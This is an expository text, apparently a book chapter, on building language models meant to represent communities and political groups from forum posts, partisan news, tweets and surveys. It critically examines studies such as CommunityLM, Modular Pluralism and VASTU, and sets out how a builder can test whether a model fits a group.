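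This requires knowing each poster's age, or whatever else defines the categories, and forums don't record it. In *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025) searched comments from 2016 to 2020 for statements such as "I'm a democrat". About 400,000 users had given their age and a similar number their gender, but only 6,118 had named a party. Cinus and colleagues then trained models to infer these attributes from the forums people used. With plenty of data, their estimates of a group's make-up had an average error below 15 percentage points. An error of 15 points could make a half-Republican forum look 35% or 65% Republican.

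Inferring party this way brings back the circularity of membership rules. The model will classify Republicans who spend their time in unusual places as Democrats, so the corrected sample will contain too few of these Republicans, who may be the ones with unusual opinions.

Post-stratification assumes that within each category, the people who post think like the people who don't, so it can't correct the error when they differ. In the earlier forum example, if supporters in both age groups post twice as often as opponents, true support is about 54% among people under 40 and 18% among older people, or 36% overall. Reweighting by age lowered the estimate from 62% to 50%, which is still 14 points too high.

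If the builder knew how likely people with each view were to post, the correction would be simple. When $n_v$ people post view $v$ and each person who holds it posts with probability $r_v$, the number who hold it is about

$$m_v = \frac{n_v}{r_v}.$$

In the earlier table, dividing the number of members who posted each view by its posting rate gives 300 for view A (120 / 40%) and 200 for view B (40 / 20%). But these rates can't be found from the posts, so the builder has to ask members privately, and that survey is better evidence of their opinions than the posts are. If nobody posts a view, both $n_v$ and $r_v$ are zero and the formula gives no answer. Weighting can't fix this, because the forum has no text expressing the view for the model to learn from. The model might still produce the missing opinion from what the base model learned elsewhere, but that opinion wouldn't come from the forum.

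Even when a few people do post a minority's view, giving their posts more weight changes how that minority sounds. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who agreed more strongly with a view were more willing to post it. The seven remaining posts for view B in the table would therefore come disproportionately from the people who hold it most strongly. Counting each post six times would restore the balance between the views, but the model would then express view B more stridently than its holders generally do.

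The only real remedy is to collect views that people didn't post. Zhao and colleagues spent $1,070 on participants for their whole project, including pilots, so most builders could afford a small private survey. A builder could also pay members who mostly read the forum to write a few paragraphs on the disputed questions, and add these to the corpus. Those members may still hold back, but they wouldn't have to worry about downvotes.

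## Using partisan news and posts as a stand-in for political groups

A builder who wants separate models of the American left and right usually looks for text that somebody has already sorted by political leaning. Rating companies publish lists of left, centre and right news outlets, and a short program can assign social media users to a party by checking which politicians they follow.

Reporters and editors write a partisan outlet's articles, and most of its readers contribute nothing to them. Ordinary partisans do write social media posts, but most posts come from the few who post a lot. Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020) matched the public accounts of 3,518 American adults to their survey answers and found that the most active 10% wrote 92% of the tweets. The median Democrat tweeted once a month, while the median Republican tweeted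 twice during the ten months studied.

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) suggest in *COMMUNITYLM* that builders can query any group's worldview if they have enough of its social media discussions or its "media diet". The media diet is weaker evidence because people read things they disagree with. Builders would need to know who reads an outlet, what else those people read and how much of it they believe.

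### Where the six corpora came from

The six models in *Modular Pluralism* were trained on corpora built earlier for a different purpose. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied whether political slant in training text makes models unfair at detecting hate speech and misinformation. They compiled left, centre and right corpora from news, and another three from Reddit.

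| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Daily Kos, HuffPost, CNN, The Washington Post, The New York Times | USA Today, Associated Press, The Hill | The Washington Times, Fox News, Breitbart |
| Reddit | Forums on a list of left-leaning ones | Forums that aren't about politics | Forums on a list of right-leaning ones |

The news articles come from a collection that Liu, Zhang and colleagues built to train software that recognises ideology (*POLITICS*, 2022). The collection covers American politics from January 2000 to June 2021. They picked eleven popular outlets and took each outlet's political leaning from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, two companies that rate media bias.

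In the balanced version of the collection, each leaning has between 772,000 and 780,000 articles. Fox News supplied 42% of the right-leaning articles but about 53% of the words, because its articles are longer. Ordinary fine-tuning weights each token equally, so Fox News would influence a model of "right-leaning news" trained on all the right-leaning articles more than the other two outlets combined.

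For Reddit, Feng and colleagues used lists of political forums from *What Sounds “Right” to Me?* (Shen and Rosé, 2021). Shen and Rosé labelled each forum left or right after reading its description and top posts. The left list includes both r/socialism and r/neoliberal, whose members disagree about capitalism. The right list includes r/AskTrumpSupporters, where outsiders ask Trump's supporters questions, so some of its text comes from opponents.

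Shen and Rosé also tested how well people can recognize ideology in a post. They showed 158 Americans pairs of posts, one by a user of left-leaning forums and one by a user of right-leaning forums, and asked which author was more likely to be on the left (or the right). The readers' agreement was 0.388, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Readers were also less likely to attribute a post to their own side if it abused an opponent. Many partisans might therefore disown part of a partisan corpus. Shen and Rosé stress that they don't assume their labels for authors are "correct".

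The "centre" Reddit corpus is the oddest of the six because it comes from non-political forums rather than from moderates as such. But Community Data Science Collective's *Political discussion in non-political online communities* reports that policy opinions were on average more common in non-political forums than in political ones, with high levels in r/Christianity and even r/funny. A model trained on this text reflects people who were discussing other topics, and any politics it picks up could lean either way.

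The partisan corpora have two smaller distortions. Feng and colleagues removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, which is sensible but makes the corpora more polite than the forums. People also write differently depending on the setting. PsyPost's *Moral tone of right wing redditors varies by context* reports that right-wing users change their moral tone between settings more than left-wing users do, so posts from a right-leaning forum show only one of the ways its members talk.

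Liu and colleagues wanted a tool for analysing ideology, and Feng and colleagues wanted to trace a source of unfairness. Their choices suited those purposes, but nobody made these labels to decide who speaks for a political group. *Modular Pluralism* treated the same folders as communities.

### What an outlet's rating measures

A bias rating describes how an outlet's coverage strikes a panel of reviewers. Under AllSides' newest method, six reviewers (two each from the left, centre and right) judge 15 headlines and 7 articles drawn at random from the outlet's homepage over several days (AllSides, 2026). AllSides first used this method on The Bulwark, which conservative critics of Donald Trump founded, and moved it from "Lean Right" to "Left", skipping two categories. A builder sorting old Bulwark articles by this rating would have labelled them right-leaning in 2025 and left-leaning a year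 later. Several of the articles that reviewers cited attacked Trump, which people can do from the right as well as the left.

Ratings of the "centre" outlets are no more stable. The Associated Press supplied 36% of the centre articles in the balanced collection. AllSides' *Associated Press* lists a "Center" rating from an editorial review in April 2020 and a "Lean Left" rating from a survey two months earlier. AllSides' *AP’s Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports that the agency moved back from "Left" to "Lean Left" in May 2026, when its average score went from −3.02 to −2.93. Under either 2026 rating, more than a third of the centre folder would belong in the left one.

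The raters also disagree with one another. Ad Fontes Media combines analysts' scores for individual articles and shows into a score for the outlet, and its *USA Today Bias and Reliability* rates the newspaper "Middle". Media Bias Fact Check's *USA Today* (2016, updated November 2026) rates it "Left-Center". The difference is small, but a builder sorting outlets into three folders still has to choose one for the newspaper. An AllSides representative told Poynter (2021) that the company's five-point scale is "inherently limited" because an outlet may fall between two categories.

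A builder can reduce the problem by recording the date and source of each rating and excluding outlets that raters disagree about. Better ratings would still describe articles, so they couldn't show whether people on the right agree with what Fox News publishes.

### What training did to the models' leanings

Feng and colleagues trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each of the six corpora. They then gave the models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. It scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (liberal to conservative). RoBERTa filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed with the statement.

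Left-leaning corpora generally moved the models left, and right-leaning ones moved them right. The most striking shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. But most shifts were fairly small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 on average, compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Adding more text and more passes over it didn't bring the model near the ends of the scale.

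Because the shifts are small, much of the base model's own leaning remains. If a model trained on right-leaning news gives a moderate answer about taxes, the moderation could come from the articles or from the base model, and a user can't tell which. *Modular Pluralism* trained a newer and much larger base model for only one pass over each corpus, so its six models may have shifted even less, though the 2023 results can't show whether they did.

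The questionnaire is also crude. Feng and colleagues list complaints that its scoring is unclear, its statements are vague and it has a libertarian bias. More importantly for someone building a model, they didn't give it to any people, so a score of −3.03 shows that the model moved in the expected direction but not that it matches how left-leaning Reddit users would score.

### How CommunityLM assigned people to parties

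CommunityLM starts from individual users, so it comes closer to modelling a group of people. Jiang and colleagues began with 1,074,650 active American Twitter users, each with at least ten original tweets both before and after the 2020 election period. The median Republican in Pew's sample would probably not have qualified. They then checked whom each user followed on a list of 473 Democratic and 457 Republican politicians:

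- A Democrat follows at least six of the Democratic politicians and none of the Republicans.
- A Republican follows at least two of the Republican politicians and none of the Democrats.

This rule labeled 182,788 users as Democrats and 72,186 as Republicans, together 23.7% of the active users. It dropped everyone who followed politicians from both parties, however strongly they identified with one. Such people aren't rare, since Pew Research Center found that 18% of Democrats on Twitter followed at least one account associated with Trump. Jiang and colleagues accurately describe the users they kept as "committed partisan" users, but they call the resulting models simply Republican and Democratic.

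Jiang and colleagues chose the unequal thresholds based on a misreading of Pew's figures. They cite Pew for the claim that 69% of Twitter users are Democrats and 26% are Republicans, but those figures cover only the most active tenth of users. EBanks and Jain (2026), in *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, repeat the mistake when they call the result consistent with Pew's estimates for Twitter as a whole.

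Jiang and colleagues cut the Democratic tweets to the same number as the Republican ones, about 4.76 million, so the ratio of Democrats to Republicans didn't affect the amount of training text. The thresholds only changed who counted as a Democrat or a Republican. Following three Republicans and no Democrats was enough to count as a Republican, but someone who followed no Republicans had to follow more than three Democrats to count as a Democrat. The people labelled Democrats therefore probably followed politics more closely than those labelled Republicans, and this could partly explain differences between the two models.

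Timing is another source of error. The tweets date from January 2019 to April 2020, but Jiang and colleagues checked whom people followed in February 2022. If somebody changed sides in between, their tweets arguing for the old party went into the new party's corpus.

Even if every user were assigned to the correct party, partisans on Twitter would still differ from partisans elsewhere, and the difference isn't the same for both parties. Among Democrats, 60% of Twitter users called themselves liberal, compared with 43% of non-users. Among Republicans, 60% of users and 62% of non-users called themselves conservative. A Twitter corpus would therefore tend to make Democrats look more liberal than their party as a whole, but wouldn't make Republicans look more conservative. Twitter users in both parties were also younger and better educated than the rest of their party.

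### What 97% accuracy means here

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on each party's tweets. They tested both models on 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as feminists and big business, that 3,080 Americans had rated from 0 to 100 in an April 2020 survey. For each name, each model completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times. A classifier scored every completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the researchers took the average as that party's attitude toward the person or group.

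Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_R$ be the average ratings by Democrats and Republicans in the survey, and $m_D$ and $m_R$ the average scores from the two models. The models get an item right if

$$(m_D - m_R)(\mu_D - \mu_R) > 0,$$

that is, if they agree with the survey about which party likes the person or group more.

| Method | Items right out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Always answer "Democrats" | 21 |
| Average the sentiment of tweets containing the full name | 26 |
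| Average the sentiment of tweets containing the surname or a similar keyword | 28 |
| GPT-3 Curie with no training on the tweets, told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican | 28 |
| The two fine-tuned models | 29.2 (average of five runs) |

The fine-tuned models scored 97.33% and the better keyword search scored 93.33%, a difference of about one item. The wording of the prompt made a larger difference, since the fine-tuned models averaged only 25.4 of the 30 items when the prompt was the bare name, without "is the". Jiang and colleagues compared four prompts on the same items used for the final score, which slightly favours the winning prompt. EBanks and Jain make the fine-tuned models' advantage look larger by giving GPT-3's score as 84.02, which comes from one of its weaker prompts. GPT-3's best prompt scored 93.50 on the same measure, against 97.29 for the fine-tuned models.

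The models learned something about the parties, since they beat a fixed guess by eight items. But the test checks only which party gives the higher average rating. Democrats gave Asian people an average of 69 and Republicans gave them 63, while for Trump the averages were 18 and 78. Both items count the same, and a pair of models that portrayed Republicans as hostile to Asian people would still get the first one right.

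The test also can't show whether a model reproduces a party's range of views. Democrats rated labor unions at about 61 on average, which could mean every Democrat gave them 61, or half gave them 100 and half gave them 22. A Democratic model that always expressed the same opinion would score as well as one that expressed the full range. The thousand completions vary, so Jiang and colleagues could have compared their spread with that of the real ratings, but they used only the average.

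### Andrew Yang, Anthony Fauci and the copied tweets

A model can pass the test even when its ratings are far from those of voters. Both models gave high ratings to Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. In the survey, Democrats gave him 49 and Republicans 29, which placed him eleventh of the 16 public figures among Democrats and eighth among Republicans. The item still counted as a success because the models correctly predicted that Democrats would rate him higher than Republicans would.

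Jiang and colleagues suggest that the sample of Twitter users caused the error, and their keyword search supports this. When they averaged the sentiment of real tweets, Yang came first among Democrats and third among Republicans. The models reproduced what Yang's fans and other users had posted about him, so better training on the same tweets wouldn't have corrected the error.

Republicans in the survey rated Anthony Fauci, then the best-known government scientist on the pandemic, at 58, above the midpoint of the scale and higher than any elected politician except Trump and Mike Pence. Yet the Republican model's most probable next word after "Dr. Fauci is a" was "liar", while the Democratic model's was "hero". In the Republican model, "liar" had a probability of just 3% and "hero" was third at 2%, so its full list of predictions was more balanced than the top word suggests. But a chatbot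 that always gave the model's most likely answer would call Fauci a liar, which doesn't match Republicans' average rating of him.

Jiang and colleagues found that, for the "is the" prompts, 64.93% of the Republican model's completions and 69.56% of the Democratic model's also appeared in the training tweets. The models had made ten passes over the corpus and memorised much of it. This helps explain why a keyword search did nearly as well, since the models were largely reproducing tweets too. Jiang and colleagues advise others to make fewer passes and to change how the model selects words. Builders who reuse the method should also follow this advice for the sake of the people who wrote the tweets, because otherwise one person's sentence from 2019 may be presented as the opinion of a party.

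EBanks and Jain propose using CommunityLM to map partisan worldviews across states, cities and congressional districts. If the original sample were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each would have about 166 Republicans. A few of them would write most of the tweets, so differences between districts on the map would mostly reflect where those few people live.

### Training on survey answers

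A survey avoids several of these problems. Respondents say which party they belong to, people who never post can take part, and each person answers a question once. A builder can fine-tune a model directly on the results by minimizing

$$L = -\sum_{(x,g)} \sum_y P_H(y \mid x,g)\,\log P_M(y \mid x,g),$$

where $P_H$ is the share of group $g$ that chose answer $y$ to question $x$ and $P_M$ is the model's probability for that answer. The loss is smallest when the two are equal. If 12% of Republicans chose an answer and the model gives it a probability near zero, the logarithm becomes a very large negative number and the loss shoots up. Training therefore pushes the model to keep minority answers. Fine-tuning on tweets has no such protection for a view that few people post.

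The results so far are encouraging. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records, each showing how one subpopulation answered one question. Fine-tuning on these cut the gap between models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods, such as describing the group in a prompt. It also worked well for surveys and subpopulations that weren't in the training data. Jo's much smaller 2026 model, trained on Pew questions, also came closer to the real shares than its untuned version did. Both results measure how well a model matches the whole distribution of answers, which is much harder than choosing between two parties, as CommunityLM did.

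A model trained this way loses much of what makes a group recognisable, including its members' reasons. Two Republicans may both oppose a trade deal, one because it costs jobs and the other because it gives power to an international court. The survey records the same answer for both. If a user asks the model why Republicans oppose the deal, it has to invent a reason from what the base model learned elsewhere.

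Surveys also leave out the group's own language, because pollsters write both the questions and the answer options. The 2020 survey asked about "illegal immigrants", a phrase that appears 2,233 times in the Republican tweets that Jiang and colleagues collected and 251 times in the same number of Democratic ones. Democrats therefore had to rate a group under a name that Republicans used about nine times as often in those tweets. A model trained on their ratings would learn how warmly Democrats feel toward these immigrants, but not what Democrats would call them.

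Finally, surveys cover only what somebody thought to ask. Suh and colleagues show that a model can extrapolate fairly well to other surveys, but those questions also came from pollsters, who tend to ask about national issues. Nobody has answers to check the model against on a local question, such as whether Republicans in one county want to sell the water company.

A builder can use survey answers to set how often the model gives each opinion, and articles or posts to supply the arguments and vocabulary for it. The arguments would still come from editors and enthusiasts, so a better version would add an open question to the survey ("Why do you think so?") and train on the replies. This costs more, and people write less in a survey box than they do on Twitter when a topic angers them, but it collects reasons from people who would otherwise give none.

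### When a partisan corpus is enough

Partisan text is a good source for how a side argues. A student preparing to debate gun control wants the best-known arguments in the words people use. Columnists and committed posters are more useful for this than typical voters, many of whom have never had to defend their position. These writers don't need to be representative, as long as the model's output is labeled as arguments from the right and includes no claims about how many people accept them.

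EBanks and Jain describe the Bridging Dictionary, a 2024 project by several of the researchers behind CommunityLM, as covering 796 politically charged terms, with statistics, summaries and examples of how each side uses them. Fox News accounts for 78% of the uses of "terrorists" in the dictionary's comparison with MSNBC. Fox applies the word mainly to foreign groups such as Hamas and the Taliban, and sometimes to political opponents at home. MSNBC also uses it for right-wing extremists and people who took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The entry names both channels, so readers know whose usage it describes and can check it.

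Partisan corpora can also improve a system that isn't meant to represent anyone, and for this they only need to differ in useful ways. Feng and colleagues found that models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text tended to do better when the targets were white people or men. On one hate speech dataset, combining the models gave an F1 score of 83.57 out of 100, compared with 81.77 for the best single model.

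As with a forum, the builder should name the model after its sources, such as "Fox News, The Washington Times and Breitbart, 2000–2021", instead of "the right". Liu and colleagues show that when Trump tested positive for COVID-19 in 2020, Daily Kos accused him of lying about the date of his test, while The Washington Times and Breitbart reported his thanks to supporters. A model trained on those outlets could fairly show a reader both versions of the story, but the reader would need a poll to find out how many Republicans were worried about his health or thought he had lied.

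## Testing whether the model fits the group

Suppose the members' meeting wants to check the Baptist congregation's finished model before it goes on the website. The builder could test whether the model picks the answer most members give, whether it gives each answer as often as they do, whether it correctly identifies which remarks they would approve of, and whether members recognise themselves in what it writes. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

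| Test | What a pass shows | A bad model that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | It knows the majority view | One that never expresses a minority view |
| Spread of answers | It gives each view about as often as the group does | One that attributes views to the wrong subgroups |
| What members value | It recognises remarks that members approve of | One that recognises them but writes nothing like them |
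| Members' own verdict | Members accept the outputs they saw | One that flatters the members who took part |

Some tests are cruder still. CommunityLM's, for example, checked only which of two parties liked a person or group more.

### Same top answer, different spread

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of percentages differ. The builder averages the two sets and works out how much more uncertain the average is than the sets themselves. If $P$ is the group's distribution of answers, $Q$ is the model's and $M$ is their average, then

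$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H(M) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The Jensen–Shannon distance, used to evaluate *Modular Pluralism*, is the square root of this result.

Say 60% of the congregation want to sell the church hall and 40% want to keep it.

| | Sell | Keep | Divergence from members |
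|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0.008 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0.236 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.007 |

Models A and B both have the right top answer, but only A keeps the minority view. For B, the average of the model's and the group's distributions is 80% to 20%, so the divergence is $0.722 - (0.971 + 0)/2 \approx 0.236$. For A, it is $0.934 - (0.971 + 0.881)/2 \approx 0.008$.

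The coin toss does slightly better than A, although it uses no information about the congregation. A model can get low divergence just by spreading its probability across the answers, so a builder should also report how often the model's top answer matches the group's.

### How well general models know Reddit communities

Lin and Wei drew the 12,149 items in *CommunityBench* from 6,919 Reddit forums. Each item pairs a post with about four comments. A model reads a profile of the forum and tries to pick the comment the forum prefers. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for forums with few subscribers, so general models seem to be least reliable for small communities.

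When predicting the whole spread, another DeepSeek model, R1, behaved much like the coin toss. It had the lowest divergence of all (0.113), but it picked the top comment only 9.6% of the time, and its ranking of the comments was almost unrelated to the real one. Accuracy that far below guessing suggests a technical problem. Lin and Wei limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off R1's lengthy reasoning before it reached an answer.

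The answer key comes from votes, and Reddit shows only a comment's net score. A score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimate the hidden counts from the comment's score and the share of upvotes among all votes on the post. If a comment had the same share as its post, a score of 10 would mean 15 upvotes out of 20 votes at a share of 75%, but 55 out of 100 at a share of 55%. To steady the estimates for comments with few votes, they add $k_0$ imaginary votes, split in the post's ratio $r$. If $U_i$ is the estimated number of upvotes for comment $i$, the community's "preference" for it is

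$$d_i = \frac{U_i + r k_0}{\sum_j (U_j + r k_0)}.$$

This is a share of upvotes, which can differ a lot from the share of members who prefer the comment, because someone who upvotes all four comments is counted four times and someone who never votes isn't counted.

Two other tasks in the benchmark are weak tests of fit. GPT-4o matched a pattern of preferences to the right forum 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the preferences, so it was mostly recognising topics. In the writing task, three AI models judged which of two replies suited a forum better. Their majority vote agreed closely with three hired annotators, but the annotators worked from the same GPT-4o-written profile and didn't have to belong to the forum.

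### Predicting what members value

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise comments that a community values. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums, including r/askscience, r/legaladvice and r/socialism. Half had scores in the top 5% for their forum and half in the bottom 70%. Leaving out the comments in between made the task easier.

Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random comment from the valued half above a random one from the other half. Random guessing scores 0.5.

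| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each forum separately | 0.74 |
| The same classifier trained on all 15 forums together | 0.73 |
| Small language models (four billion parameters) fine-tuned on the comments | 0.64–0.71 |
| Best prompted model, GPT-4o, given the forum's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Ranking comments by how free of toxicity they are | 0.45 |

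With a plain prompt, language models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. GPT-4o tended to reject short witty replies, swearing, and in-jokes on gaming forums, and to approve comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of an expert forum's standards. The prompted models output only yes or no, which lowers the score of a model that outputs no too often. But the fine-tuned models also output only a label and still did better.

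Goyal and colleagues conclude that recognising local preferences requires training on each community. Their evidence that training beats prompting is fairly strong, but their evidence for separate models is weaker. The best classifier gained only 0.01 from separate training, so much of what it learned must apply to all 15 forums.

Votes are also an imperfect record of what members value. Van Nuenen found that votes on r/relationship_advice reward bluntness, so a model tested against such votes could do well just by favouring blunt comments.

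### Results for newer models

The *VASTU* comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the newest model that Goyal and colleagues prompted was GPT-5-mini. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro could reproduce the reactions of 207 Reddit forums to pandemic news in 2020. The models wrote comments on news articles under three conditions: without the forum's name, with its name, and with its name, its self-description and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 then labelled the tone and attitude of the models' comments and of each forum's most upvoted comments.

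Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the forum's name made it much better at ranking forums by how positive they were on average, but helped only slightly in matching a forum's attitude on a particular article, which it did 59% of the time without the name and 63% with it. Copying the top real comment would have matched 68% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. There was far more room on tone, where the model matched one of the real comments only about a third of the time.

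A model can match how often a group is sarcastic without matching the group's tone on particular articles. Without the forum's name, 35% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's comments were sarcastic, compared with 22% of the real ones. With the name, description and reasoning, its share fell to 22.5%, but it was no better at matching the tone for a given article. The full instructions improved the match in tone for 88 forums and worsened it for another 88.

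Survey data show a similar pattern. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with people's answers to four World Values Survey questions. It divides respondents into as many as 687 narrow groups by country, age, education and other attributes. The median score for matching each group's answers was 0.83 out of 1, but the median for structure, which measures whether the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model, was only 0.06. Sampling noise in the survey would lower even a perfect model's structure score, but probably not nearly as far as 0.06.

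Da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned six of the models on Mexican survey answers. This moved the average answer 0.038 closer to Mexico's but lowered a combined score for representing groups within Mexico by 0.010. Similarly, the congregation's model could match the 60–40 split over the hall but represent older members as wanting to sell it when they actually want to keep it. Stronger models released since both studies may do better.

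### Flattening

A builder who reads one answer at a time can easily miss flattening, because each answer may be plausible. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared answers from 3,200 Americans with those of four models from 2023 told to answer as members of 16 groups, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with ADHD. They collected 100 answers per group to each question and sorted them into five categories, for example by how hard the answer made life in America seem. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people did.

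When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns. Real participants described more complicated situations, such as being transmasculine and using both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, including those of rare answers. Later tuning on average preferences probably contributes too, as they suspect it does in the GPT models. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's text became incoherent, and it still varied less than people's answers by every measure of meaning.

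Only a prompt guided these models. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on text linked to its authors' identities, so a community language model might flatten differences within the group less. A builder can test this by asking the model one open question 100 times and comparing its answers with those of 100 community members.

### Training and testing on ratings

Some builders train on a group's ratings instead of its writing. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then fine-tuned seven models on one group's ratings at a time.

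The choice of group had a small effect. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3 percentage points, and training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5. Members of the same group often disagreed, with agreement scores of only 0.33 to 0.44 out of 1.

How disagreement among raters was handled mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for unanimous ratings only. Part of that difference may come from the amount of data, because raters disagreed on 85% of the responses.

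This is evidence that a group's ratings affect a model, but it doesn't show that the model fits the group, because GPT-4o-mini, rather than the groups, scored the outputs. Conservatives had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, so the two groups apparently apply different standards. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the liberals', it will give a higher score to the model trained on their ratings, even if each model fits its own group perfectly.

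A rating test can also go wrong because of the answers it offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four responses to everyday requests. Three of the four were designed to differ in their values, for instance between traditional and secular ones. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their values aligned with only 41% of people's preference scores.

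Sets of four responses drawn from one model in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%. If every response in a test is secular, believers have to pick a secular one, so a model meant to represent a church could pass the test even if it were thoroughly secular.

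The researchers used the second method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a builder can compare a model with the spread of their choices. But despite the dataset's name, the researchers sampled by country, so a builder who wants to model Italian Catholics would still have to survey them.

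### Asking the members

Community members can notice mistakes that no answer key covers. For *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities each judged 40 AI-generated stories about their own community. They all identified with the community, had lived experience of its region and regularly used its language. The representatives of each community then held three discussions, starting with the stories they had agreed about, and could revise their judgements. Collecting individual ratings first is sensible because it records disagreement before the most confident people can influence the others.

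Outsiders' ratings of a model are a poor substitute for ratings from the group it serves. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025), people from groups targeted by hate speech rated AI-written replies to it lower than other people did on relevance, factuality and two other qualities. Testing only with outsiders would have made the system look better than it did to the people it is meant to defend.

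Members also disagree. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), speakers of African American English and of queer slang used chatbots that imitated their speech. One speaker of African American English found the chatbot "very relatable", while others called its language unnatural and inauthentic. An average rating would hide that split, so builders should publish the full range of ratings.

Involving members before the test exists also helps. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that criteria written with a community's help can make measurements more valid. As a check that takes less work, it suggests showing members criteria that a language model wrote. If these differ greatly from how members see the subject, the builder should work more closely with them.

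### Why a forum can't test its own model

Builders often compare a model's output with the text it was trained on. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) collected 2.6 million tweets about diet and body image and identified six communities by who retweeted whom, including one that promoted eating disorders and one that opposed them. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on up to 10,000 tweets from each community, then compared the output with those same tweets.

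A classifier recognised the right community more often in the fine-tuned models' tweets (an F1 score of 0.53) than in those of a model given only 250 tweets in its prompt (0.40). An annotator with expertise in eating disorders preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 of 300 pairs. Chu and colleagues had removed near-copies and asked about topics that were rare in the corpus, so the models had done more than memorise individual tweets.

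Chu and colleagues then gave each model an eating disorder questionnaire. On one risk measure, the model trained on tweets promoting eating disorders scored 45.0 and the one trained on tweets opposing them scored 13.3. No community members filled in the questionnaire, so nobody knows how close the models' scores are to the members' own. The researchers argue that screening individuals in such communities would be impractical and potentially unethical. That is a fair reason not to screen them, but without that comparison the result is evidence only about the tweets.

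In the earlier example, an evenly split group had forum posts that ended up 86% in favour of one view. A model that reproduces the posts has a divergence of 0 from other posts on the forum and 0.11 from the group. These figures are reversed for a model that answers 50–50, as the group would, so a builder who tests on the forum will choose the wrong model. Testing on posts held back from training doesn't help, because they passed through the same filters as the rest.

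Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a model against a sample recruited independently of its training data. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared OpinionGPT, a set of models trained on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman, with the World Values Survey, which doesn't recruit people through those forums. On 193 questions, OpinionGPT matched the groups' answers better than a model that was only instructed to answer as a member. But neither reproduced the correlations between answers to different questions. If groups that value family highly also tend to value respect for authority, a model can get the percentages for each question right and still miss that connection.

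### A test the builder can fail

The congregation and its builder could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, write down the name the model will carry, what that name claims, and the results that would rule it out.
2. Recruit perhaps 400 people who meet the membership rule, using a register or another route that doesn't depend on the message board. Include people who never post, and leave out anyone whose text trained the model. A group too small for this can ask everyone and report contributors separately.
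3. Ask them new questions in private, including some on which members probably differ from outsiders. Put the same questions to the model many times.
4. Calculate two reference scores. One is the divergence between two random halves of the sample, which for halves of 200 people and four possible answers will average about 0.005 through chance alone. The other is the untuned base model's divergence from the members.
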